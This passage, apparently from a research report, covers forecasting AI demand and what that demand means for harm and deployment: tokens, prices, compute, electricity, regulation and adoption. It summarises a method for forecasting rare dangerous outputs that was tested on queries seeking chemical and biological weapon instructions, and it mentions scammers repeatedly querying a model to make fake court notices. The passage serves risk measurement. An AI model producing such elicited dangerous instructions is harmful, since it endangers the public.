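For four errors of a factor of two, the right-hand side is 2 × ln(2), so the combined error is a factor of four.

The formula also shows where more research would help. Suppose the number of consultations is uncertain by a factor of 10, and tokens per consultation and computing per token are each uncertain by a factor of 2. The combined error is a factor of about 12. Learning tokens per consultation and computing per token exactly would reduce the combined error only to 10, while cutting the error in the number of consultations from 10 to 5 would reduce it to 6.6.

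Errors in the four factors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the AI turns out to be better than expected, more people will use it, they will return more often, and they will give it longer documents to read, so three of the four estimates will be too low. If each estimate is typically off by a factor of two, and those three errors move together while the error in computing per token is independent, the typical combined error is a factor of about nine. Some errors may offset each other, since a supplier whose customers use far more tokens than planned has a strong reason to reduce the computing needed per token.

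### Errors in the elasticity

When forecasters extrapolate from prices, the price fall magnifies any error in the elasticity. If the price falls by a factor of r and the elasticity is e, the constant-elasticity curve multiplies use by r^e. If the forecaster's estimate of e is too high by d, the curve multiplies use by r^(e + d) instead, so the forecast is too high by a factor of r^d.

| Error in the elasticity (d) | Price falls 2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
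|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |

After a 10% price cut, an error of 0.5 in the price elasticity changes the forecast by about 5%, a difference that would be hard to notice. Over the 24-fold fall in the full cost of a legal consultation, the same error changes the forecast by a factor of 4.9.

The same formula shows the size of a Jevons paradox. If the price and the computing per task both fall by a factor of r, total computing changes by

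r^e ÷ r = r^(e − 1)

Two of the elasticity estimates from OpenRouter's records were 1.11 and 0.78. After a thousandfold fall in price, the higher estimate implies about 2.1 times as much computing as before, and the lower one about a fifth as much. The estimates differ by only 0.33, but the higher one would lead a supplier to build data centres and the lower one to shut them. The margin of error around the 1.11 alone, roughly 0.7 to 1.5, implies anything from an eighth of today's computing to 32 times as much.

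A thousandfold fall may not be far off. The price of a given level of capability has been falling by 71% a year, and at that rate it would fall by a factor of 1,000 in about five and a half years. Energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and at a tenfold rate it would fall by the same factor in three years. But nobody knows whether either elasticity would hold over such a large fall.

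### Tokens per request

The number of tokens per use has recently been growing very fast, so forecasters can't treat it as a technical constant. Zhang and colleagues report that, among coding agents, the average request grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. A forecaster who predicted the number of requests in October exactly, but assumed they would be as long as in March, would have forecast only about a third of the tokens.

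Extending the trend does not work either. Growth of 2.9 times in seven months is about sixfold a year. At that rate, the average request would be a billion tokens long after five more years, or about 10,000 novels. The growth has to slow, but the data do not show when.

Request length may depend on price, since cheaper tokens let developers give a model more to read. Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate this response, but it was positive with one set of statistical methods and negative with another, partly because developers send their most complex work to the most capable models. They therefore set it to zero. A forecaster who does the same should treat the zero as a placeholder for an unknown effect.

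Part of the growth comes from a change in what people use models for. The average request on OpenRouter grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues found. Figures from Borri and colleagues imply an average of about 21,000 by the middle of 2026. Agent and coding tasks made up only about a quarter of requests by then but used two-thirds of the tokens.

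Borri and colleagues also count tokens by whether the model ended its reply by calling a software tool, such as a database search. These "agentic" tokens grew about 200-fold in a year, from 1.8 trillion in September 2025 to 371 trillion in September 2026. All other tokens grew 5.7-fold, from 19.6 trillion to 112 trillion. Someone who had correctly predicted the growth of other tokens in September 2025, and applied that rate to all tokens, would have forecast a total of 123 trillion for September 2026, when the actual total was about four times as large.

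However, token growth overstates the growth in computing because many of the tokens are repeats. A model keeps no memory between requests, so an agent resends the whole conversation each time. The provider can store, or cache, the results of processing the earlier part and reuse them with much less computing. The median request from a coding agent had 119,000 cached tokens and only 875 new ones, according to measurements cited in *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026).

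Prices give a rough idea of how much computing this saves. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) lists October 2026 prices for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol of $2 per million new input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones. The input of that median request therefore costs about 1.4 cents, compared with 24 cents if every token were new. Cached tokens cost between a fifth and a fiftieth of the full price, depending on the model, and suppliers may not set the discount in proportion to the computing saved. Output tokens cost five times as much as new input tokens for the same model, so a careful forecaster would count new, cached and output tokens separately.

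In the legal-advice example, suppose 40,000 of the 50,000 tokens in a consultation come from the cache, and each cached token needs a twentieth as much computing as a new one. The consultation then needs as much computing as 12,000 new tokens, and the 4.2 trillion tokens a year need as much as about 1 trillion new ones.

### Growth above and below plan

Even AI companies, which have the best data on their own customers, have recently both overestimated and underestimated demand. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that the company had planned for tenfold growth in a year. Instead, revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*).

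That headline is wrong because 80-fold is the annualised growth. The company roughly tripled in the quarter, and tripling in each of four quarters gives 81-fold growth. This fits the revenue figures in VentureBeat, which show annualised revenue rising from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April. The plan of tenfold growth a year implied growth of about 1.8 times per quarter, so after three months demand was about 1.7 times the plan. It would have been eight times the plan only after a year at the same pace.

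A forecasting error of 1.7 times was still enough to leave Anthropic short of computing capacity. Most of the capacity it had ordered from other suppliers would not arrive until late 2026 or early 2027, so it rented the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 AI chips. The data centre belonged to Elon Musk's xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, had never attracted enough users to fill it. The rental partly corrected for Anthropic's underestimate of demand and xAI's overestimate.

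OpenAI had the opposite problem later in the year. Its revenue growth has reportedly stalled since it released GPT-6.2 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) gives figures from the Wall Street Journal's sources. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and 20% below what the company had hoped for. It had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, and extending that pace for two months would have produced a forecast of about $66 billion.

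Insiders said that customers had not increased their spending, which suggests that the error was more in uses per user or the price of each use than in the number of users. But revenue is a poor measure of computing, because the need for computing can grow while revenue stays flat. After an 80% price cut like the one OpenAI made to GPT-5.6 Luna in July, a customer who spends the same amount gets five times as many tokens.

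### Use under a limit

When a supplier runs short of computing, it usually limits how much each customer can use, so its records show only the use it allowed. Before the Colossus deal, Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use its coding agent, Claude Code, in any five-hour period, and some complained that the limits were getting stricter. Once it had the extra capacity, it doubled the five-hour limits and stopped lowering them at peak hours for its individual plans.

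Suppose the legal service allows each user five consultations a year. Of every 100 users, 80 want two consultations and 20 want twelve, so together they want 400. The records show 160 from the first group and 100 from the second, a total of 260, which is 35% too low. If the supplier raises the limit to ten, the records show 360. An analyst would see growth of 38% in a year when demand had not changed.

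Forecasters can check usage data for signs that a limit is hiding demand. If the limit is five consultations and a fifth of users stop at exactly five, it is probably holding them back, but their records cannot show whether they wanted six or sixty. Counting refused requests doesn't reveal how many consultations people wanted, because one person may try many times. The most reliable check is to lift the limit for a random sample of users and measure how many consultations they use.

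Limits can also drive customers away, and then their demand disappears from the records. In the spring of 2026, some Claude Code users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. They mostly complained about performance, and Anthropic later admitted to three software bugs in that period, so it is hard to know how much of the loss the shortage caused.

Flat monthly fees are one reason to expect the opposite error. Subscribers pay nothing for an extra request, so without a limit some would use far more than they would buy at a price per token. A supplier that plans to charge by the token should not treat unlimited use under a subscription as its demand.

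### Buying too much or too little

A company that cannot forecast its demand accurately still has to choose how much computing to buy. In February 2026, three months before he described the shortage, Amodei explained why he would rather buy too little (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). A data centre takes one to two years to build or reserve, so a company has to order computing for revenue it does not have yet. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was on track for about $10 billion in 2026. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion.

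Amodei said that if Anthropic committed $1 trillion to computing and revenue came to $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Revenue after two years would be only $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and $100 billion if tenfold growth arrived a year late. A company that buys too little computing loses the profit on the sales it turns away, but it stays in business and can buy more later.

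The same trade-off exists for a company that is in no danger of bankruptcy. Economists call it the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. The seller earns the most, on average, by ordering the quantity for which

chance that demand exceeds the order = cost per unit ÷ price per unit

Suppose each dollar of computing brings the legal service $1.50 in revenue. The supplier should then buy an amount of capacity that demand has a two-in-three chance of exceeding. If the range of 28 million to 252 million consultations has an 80% chance of containing the true figure, and errors are symmetric on a log scale, that amount is enough for about 58 million consultations. If each dollar brings in $3, the best amount rises to about 121 million. The supplier should buy capacity for the central estimate of 84 million only if revenue is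 twice the cost.

Amodei's argument is convincing for one company, but much less so for a whole industry. Anthropic could recover from its shortage within weeks because a competitor had overbuilt. If every supplier had been as careful as Anthropic, there would have been no spare data centre to rent, and customers would have faced strict limits for longer. Underestimating demand also does more harm when customers can switch to a rival and stay there.

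Around 2000, telecoms companies made the mistake that Amodei feared. In the late 1990s people in the industry often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It had briefly grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs estimated in 1998 that it was doubling only about once a year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold.

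Companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and much of it stayed unused for years. Planners had overestimated both the traffic and the amount of fibre needed to carry a given amount of traffic. New equipment could send many colours of light down one strand, so each strand carried much more data than before. A chip order would be too large in the same way if it assumed too many tokens and too much computing per token. Prices for long-distance capacity collapsed, and the network builders Global Crossing and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in 2002, although fraud also contributed to WorldCom's failure.

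Unused fibre lasts for decades, and later internet companies bought or leased it cheaply. AI chips lose their value much faster. Smith and colleagues assume they last five years on average, and some industry experts have suggested one to three years for heavily used ones. If customers arrive five years after a data centre is filled with chips, those chips will have little value left.

### Forecasts of data-centre electricity

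Electricity forecasts for data centres have a longer record than forecasts of AI use. In 2016, Berkeley Lab predicted that electricity demand from American data centres would stay flat, according to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*, an annotated comparison of the laboratory's studies. By late 2024, it estimated that demand had tripled over the previous decade and would double or triple again by 2028. Much of the growth came from a kind of server that hardly existed at the time of the first forecast. In 2018, almost none of the country's 16.3 million servers had AI chips, but by 2024, 4.2 million servers did.

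The 2024 forecast, by contrast, was slightly too high. In the laboratory's 2026 update, Smith and colleagues put American data centres' electricity use in 2024 at 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each), the low end of the earlier range. The estimate fell mainly because companies had installed fewer AI chips than the data suggested, and because servers answering requests used less power than the laboratory had assumed.

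The newest forecasts for 2030 differ considerably:

| Forecast | Area | Electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | United States | 649 TWh (521 to 843) |
| Electric Power Research Institute, 2026 | United States | about 390 to 800 TWh |
| IEA, 2025 | United States | about 430 TWh |
| IEA, 2025 | World | 945 TWh |
| IEA, 2026 | World | 950 TWh |

The Berkeley Lab and IEA forecasts are hard to reconcile. If American data centres use 649 TWh in 2030 and the world's use 950 TWh, only about 300 TWh is left for all other countries combined. The IEA's 2025 forecast left more than 500 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about how many servers and AI chips companies will install.

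Neither organisation starts from a count of users. Smith and colleagues multiply the number of chips that market analysts expect companies to buy by the power each chip draws, then add cooling and other equipment. Demand for AI affects their result mainly through those purchases, which reflect what the buyers expect. Chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, so beyond that the analysts are guessing. Between successive editions of the data, the analysts cut their forecast of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half but raised their forecast of revenue from the chips, because buyers were moving to fewer, more powerful ones.

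The laboratory also tested its assumptions one at a time. Forecast electricity use in 2030 falls to 578 TWh with 15% fewer AI chips, and to 590 TWh if the chips last four years instead of five. It rises to 782 TWh if the servers answering requests run at 30% of their maximum instead of 20% and draw more power when idle. Only this test resembles a change in what users ask for, and it has the largest effect.

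The outer limits, 521 and 843 TWh, assume that the errors in all the uncertain factors go in the same direction, which Smith and colleagues call unlikely. If the errors behind the 578 and 590 figures were independent, the formula for combining errors would give a typical low case of about 559 TWh, whereas applying both in full gives about 526. The laboratory's 2024 forecast gave only such extremes and no central estimate, so readers could not tell which part of the range was most likely.

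The highest and lowest estimates differ by only a factor of 1.6, compared with 1,000 for the legal service. The range is narrower partly because adding up the whole country's data centres averages out some errors, but also because the laboratory left out technological breakthroughs, shifts in the market and shortages of power. It therefore covers only outcomes in which the current trend in chip purchases continues.

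The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* set out its 2025 forecast and three alternative cases, for faster uptake, greater efficiency and tighter bottlenecks. Its 2026 update describes demand as the result of three uncertain trends, in efficiency, uptake and the kinds of task people give AI. If every conventional internet search became a simple AI text query, those queries would use under 4 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use now. Video generation, long reasoning and agents' tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query.

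A small change in the mix of queries can outweigh a large gain in efficiency. If 1% of queries use 1,000 times as much energy as the rest, average energy per query is about 11 times as high as it would be without them, which would cancel a year of tenfold improvement in efficiency. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) accordingly attributes its projected growth to new ways of using AI rather than to more of the same queries.

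Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold and the centres ran only identical tasks, the number of tasks must have risen 15-fold, but major providers reported only about three times as many active users. The remaining factor of five must come from more tasks per user, heavier tasks or the training of new models. The IEA says there are no comprehensive statistics on how often and how intensively people use AI.

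Total data-centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection, but one year is a weak test of a five-year forecast. Shortages of chips, gas turbines and grid connections limit how fast data centres can grow, so near-term electricity use is easier to predict than demand. The IEA cites these shortages as a reason for keeping its 2030 figure almost unchanged while investment surged. A forecast can therefore be accurate for several years because supply is short, even if its demand estimate is far too low.

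The legal service would add very little to any of these totals. Even if each consultation used a kilowatt-hour, 84 million of them would use 0.084 TWh, less than 0.01% of the IEA's figure for 2030. National forecasts depend on thousands of such services together, so errors specific to one service, such as how many tenants trust its advice, would largely average out. An error in how fast prices fall, or in how many tokens an agent uses, would affect all the services.

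## From demand to forecasts of harm and deployment

A seriously wrong answer from the legal service could cost a tenant a home. The simplest way to forecast how often that will happen is

expected incidents = uses × incidents per use

If one consultation in 10,000 contains a seriously wrong answer, the combined estimate of 84 million consultations a year implies 8,400 such answers. The lowest estimate, 10 million, implies 1,000, and the highest, 1 billion, implies 100,000.

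The 84 million estimate is a midpoint on a log scale, which is too low for calculating expected incidents. If demand is equally likely to be 28 million, 84 million or 252 million, the average is 121 million and the expected number of incidents is about 12,100. The average is higher than 84 million because demand can exceed that figure by 168 million but fall short of it by only 56 million.

The rate per use is also hard to measure. If testers check 30,000 consultations and find no serious errors, the true rate could still be one in 10,000, because a service with that error rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. At half an hour per check, lawyers would need 15,000 hours for the test, and even after a clean result there could be 8,400 incidents a year.

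The estimate of 8,400 incidents is the right figure for a supplier preparing for complaints, but it does not measure the harm the service adds. If lawyers make serious errors at the same rate, the service adds no incidents in the consultations it replaces, which number at most 10 million. At least 7,400 of the incidents come from induced use, by people who would otherwise have had a relative's guess or no advice. Some of these people would have lost their homes anyway, so not all of these incidents are added harm.

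### Failures too rare to appear in tests

Some failures are so rare that demand determines whether they happen at all. For a failure that occurs once in 100 million consultations:

| Consultations a year | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 84 million | 0.84 | 57% |
| 1,000 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

Testers would need about 300 million clean consultations to be fairly sure the rate was no higher than that. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, for AI in general, events developers never observe in testing are likely to become prominent at the scale of public use.

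Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to forecast such failures from a much smaller test. They use the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that looks safe after one answer may produce a dangerous one in every 5,000, and this share is called its elicitation probability, p. The method has five steps:

1. Collect test queries, say 1,000, that resemble the ones users will send.
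2. Estimate p for each query, for example by having the model answer it many times.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Plot the ten highest scores against ln(n), where one query in n scores at least that high, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after launch, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods larger than any on record.

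In the legal-advice example, suppose one test query in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. Between these two points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The line implies that it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries. At 84 million queries it reaches about 1.7, so the worst query would produce the dangerous answer about 19% of the time, although no test query produced it much more than once in 1,000 attempts.

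The 19% forecast for the worst query depends only weakly on demand. It would be 11% at 10 million queries and 29% at 1 billion. A hundredfold error in demand therefore changes this forecast by a factor of 2.6, but changes the expected number of incidents by a factor of 100.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 or more. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

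| What they forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among all queries | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries with p above a set level | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous answer (from 1,000 queries) | factor of 20 | factor of about 320 |

A few very bad misses raised the average error to a factor of 50, and most of the probabilities were tiny. Forecasts of the highest p were still within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance. In a smaller, more realistic test of whether sampled answers contained useful instructions, the typical error was a factor of only about 1.5.

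The largest deployments in these tests were at most 1,000 times the size of the test set. Going from 1,000 queries to 84 million is an 84,000-fold extrapolation, and nobody can check the fitted line at that scale before launch. The line is also fitted to ten points, so a different sample of test queries could change the slope.

Later work improves parts of the method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of single rare events more precisely, which would help with the second step. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the method to AI agents and trains them so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst results. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries closely matched the worst-case risk in the other 70%. Extrapolating by a factor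 of only 2.3 offers little support for forecasts about millions of users.

Another approach is to run a model on prompts that resemble real use and count its failures, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this approach also becomes imprecise when a behaviour is rare enough.

### When the new users are different

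Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same mix of people. They suggest a small trial launch as one way to get realistic queries, but note that it cannot capture later changes. Hostile users may adapt to the model, and people may start using it for things that nobody tried during the trial.

Induced users are the most likely source of such a change. A test on lawyers' existing clients would include people who know that their problem is legal and know which letters to bring. Someone who has never consulted a lawyer may leave out the date on an eviction notice, and may have nobody to check the answer. If the 10 million replaced consultations go seriously wrong once in 10,000 times and the 74 million induced ones three times in 10,000, the total is 23,200 incidents. That is nearly three times the original forecast, even though the demand forecast was right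 and only the mix of users was wrong.

Today's heaviest AI users differ from the people who might use it later. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports four surveys of American workers conducted between August 2025 and May 2026. Use was highest in management and professional jobs, and lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve physical work or direct contact with people. Some of the low-use work involves care or safety, where a mistake can injure someone. If AI spreads into those jobs, harm per use could rise even if the model stays the same.

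Hostile users may also respond more strongly to a lower price. A scammer who wants a convincing fake court notice might need a thousand attempts, which would cost $300,000 at a lawyer's fee, if a lawyer agreed to help, but only $3,000 at $3 each. If 500 scammers did this, they would make 500,000 queries, or 0.6% of the total. A trial with ordinary clients would probably include no scammers.

### User numbers in law

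The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies that run these services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to minors, users' health and elections, and pay for independent audits. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission applied these rules to ChatGPT as a search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

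By then, ChatGPT was far above the threshold. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of its search function (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). These are only some of ChatGPT's users (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

OpenAI's earlier reports gave averages of 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025 and 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. At the growth rate between those two reports, the average would have passed the 45 million threshold about two weeks after the first period ended. The strictest duties will apply about fifteen months after the second period, when the average was already 2.7 times the threshold. A company that underestimates its growth may therefore have plenty of time to prepare, but during those months the public goes without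 the audits that the law eventually requires at that size.

Averaging over six months adds to the delay. A service growing by 20% a month has about 68 million users by the time its six-month average reaches 45 million.

Suppose the country in the legal-advice example had a similar rule, with a threshold of 10 million monthly users. The central estimate of 84 million consultations a year is 7 million a month, which would keep the service below the threshold. If nobody asked twice in a month, the service would reach the threshold at 120 million consultations a year. If the range of 28 million to 252 million has an 80% chance of containing the true figure, the chance of passing 120 million is about one in three, but a supplier that planned only for the central estimate would not prepare for an audit.

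The EU's AI Act relies less on user numbers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra testing and incident reporting, if the developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The Commission can add other models to this category, based on criteria that include the number of registered users. For this purpose, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers know before launch how much computing they used for training, so the main test needs no demand forecast. But it would not cover a model that was trained with less computing and became very popular, so the other criteria are useful.

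The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their thresholds mainly by what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon. User numbers can still affect how these companies release a model. A company that is unsure how people will use a model can start with a small group and expand access as evidence comes in.

### The people who check the answers

The supplier could pay lawyers to check the riskiest 1% of answers before users see them. If each check took half an hour, 84 million consultations would require 420,000 hours of checking a year, or 280 lawyers working 1,500 hours each. The range of 28 million to 252 million consultations would require 93 to 840 lawyers.

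If the supplier hires 280 lawyers and demand turns out to be 120 million, 1.2 million answers will need checking and the lawyers can check only 840,000. At the end of the year 360,000 answers will still be waiting, which is about five months' work. A tenant whose hearing is in three weeks can't wait that long, so the supplier will be tempted to release the answers unchecked.

The rate at which errors get through then depends on demand. Suppose two answers in 10,000 are seriously wrong, the lawyers catch half of the errors in the answers they check, and the supplier releases any answers they have no time to check. At the planned 84 million consultations, the lawyers can check every answer, and 8,400 errors get through. At 120 million there are 24,000 errors, of which the lawyers still catch only 8,400, so 15,600 get through. When demand is 43% higher than planned, 86% more errors get through.

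The country would probably have enough lawyers to do the checking. If the service replaced 5 million ordinary consultations, it would free 2.5 million hours of lawyers' time, about six times what the checks would take at 84 million consultations. Hiring and training the lawyers before the backlog builds up would be difficult, and some may not want the work.

### How forecasts of AI adoption have done

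Forecasters can judge how far to trust adoption forecasts by checking the few that have come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks several hundred experts for forecasts every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030.

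The survey behind this question put the actual figure at 5.7% in August 2025, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 6.3%, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The share at the end of 2025 was therefore probably about 6%, so the experts' forecast, made only months earlier, was about a third too low.

Much of that error came from the starting figure. The organisers told the experts that the share was 2% in September 2024, but the survey's researchers later revised their estimate for late 2024 to 4.1%. The experts expected the share to double by the end of 2025, but it grew by only about half, so they overestimated its growth even though their forecast for the level of use was too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number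 you have just seen, among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

The later forecasts still look reasonable. If the share keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will be about 9% at the end of 2027 and 20% at the end of 2030. If it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year, it will be about 8% and 12%. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter expecting 9% or less and another quarter expecting 30% or more.

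Most of the growth in assisted hours so far has come from more workers using generative AI. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, a relative increase of 39%. Assisted hours rose by 54% over roughly the same period, which implies that hours per user rose by only about 10%.

An adoption forecast also has to specify how adoption is measured. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in late 2025 about 18% of American firms had adopted AI and about 41% of workers used generative AI for work. TechInformed cites a third figure from the same note, an estimate that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. A forecast of "40% adoption by the end of 2025" would have been about right, far too high or far too low, depending on which of these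 measures the judges used.

Forecasters have more experience with AI capabilities, where they have mostly underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. On four AI benchmarks, the best general forecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the field 24.6%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a similar miss in 2026. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year, the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, while the survey was still open.

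In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judges that company leaders have instead been slightly too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027* was also slightly too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%.

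Raising an adoption forecast just because capability forecasts have been too low would be a mistake. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The best general forecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. This question is more like a demand forecast than a question about benchmark scores would be, because the result depended on somebody paying for the machines. Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, which is easy to compute for adoption too.

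### When harm changes demand

The calculations so far treat demand as fixed, but incidents can reduce it. Suppose every 1,000 serious errors a year put off 2% of the legal service's users. A service that would otherwise give 84 million consultations then settles at about 72 million, and one that would give 252 million settles at about 168 million. The ninefold range of 28 million to 252 million narrows to about sixfold, because the most popular service generates the most bad publicity. The 2% is invented, and a forecaster would need evidence from real incidents to replace it.

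Rules can have a similar effect. Bick and colleagues found that clerical and administrative workers use AI less than their tasks would predict. They suggest, but did not test, that privacy and compliance rules may be part of the reason, along with modest technology skills. The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel named restrictive regulation and cultural resistance among nine possible barriers to adoption, and the organisers will ask them in 2030 which ones mattered. But a rule does not always reduce total use. Submissions to arXiv, for example, set a record in the first month of its cap.

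Safeguards reduce use by adding effort. A ten-minute identity check would take $3.33 worth of a legal service user's time, raising the full cost of a consultation from $13 to $16.33. Under the survey's logit model, the service's share would fall only from 40% to 39%, but with a constant elasticity of one, consultations would fall by 20%. The predicted drop in use from a safeguard therefore also depends on the choice of demand curve.

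Users who leave because of a safeguard may switch to a less safe service. Suppose the identity check halves the error rate to one in 20,000 consultations, but a fifth of the 84 million consultations move to a general chatbot that makes three serious errors in every 10,000. The legal service then causes 3,360 incidents and the chatbot 5,040. The total is 8,400, the same as before the safeguard, but a supplier that counted only its own incidents would report a 60% fall.

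### Capability or scale

Some argue that total demand hardly matters for the most severe risks, and for deliberate misuse this is sound. A model that could help someone cause a mass-casualty attack is dangerous if a handful of people misuse it, and a hundred million tenants asking about their deposits add nothing to that danger. The capability thresholds in company frameworks reflect this reasoning. The forecaster still has to estimate how many hostile people will use the model and how often they will try. In the misuse experiments by Jones and colleagues, each query was an attempt to get dangerous instructions, so a forecaster who counted all consultations instead would greatly overstate the risk.

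Surveys are little use for estimating how many people would use the service to carry out an attack, because those people are unlikely to tell an interviewer. Records of attempts that existing services have blocked would be a better starting point, although they leave out the attempts that went unnoticed.

The opposite view is that scale is itself a risk, mainly because millions of people depend on the same model. Different lawyers make different mistakes, but a model that is wrong about a new eviction law may mislead everyone who asks about it. Suppose such a flaw has a 1% chance of arising in any year and would then spoil 1% of the 84 million consultations. The expected number of spoiled consultations is 8,400 a year, the same as if one in 10,000 went wrong independently. But the flaw would spoil 840,000 consultations in one year out of 100, on average, and none in the other years. Courts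 and legal-aid offices could not handle 840,000 errors at once, though they could handle 8,400 scattered over a year.

Total demand therefore matters a great deal for forecasting accidents and the staff needed to repair the damage, but much less for forecasting deliberate attacks. A forecaster of attacks should focus on how capable the model is and who can get access to it, since even a tenfold error in the number of ordinary users would change the forecast little.
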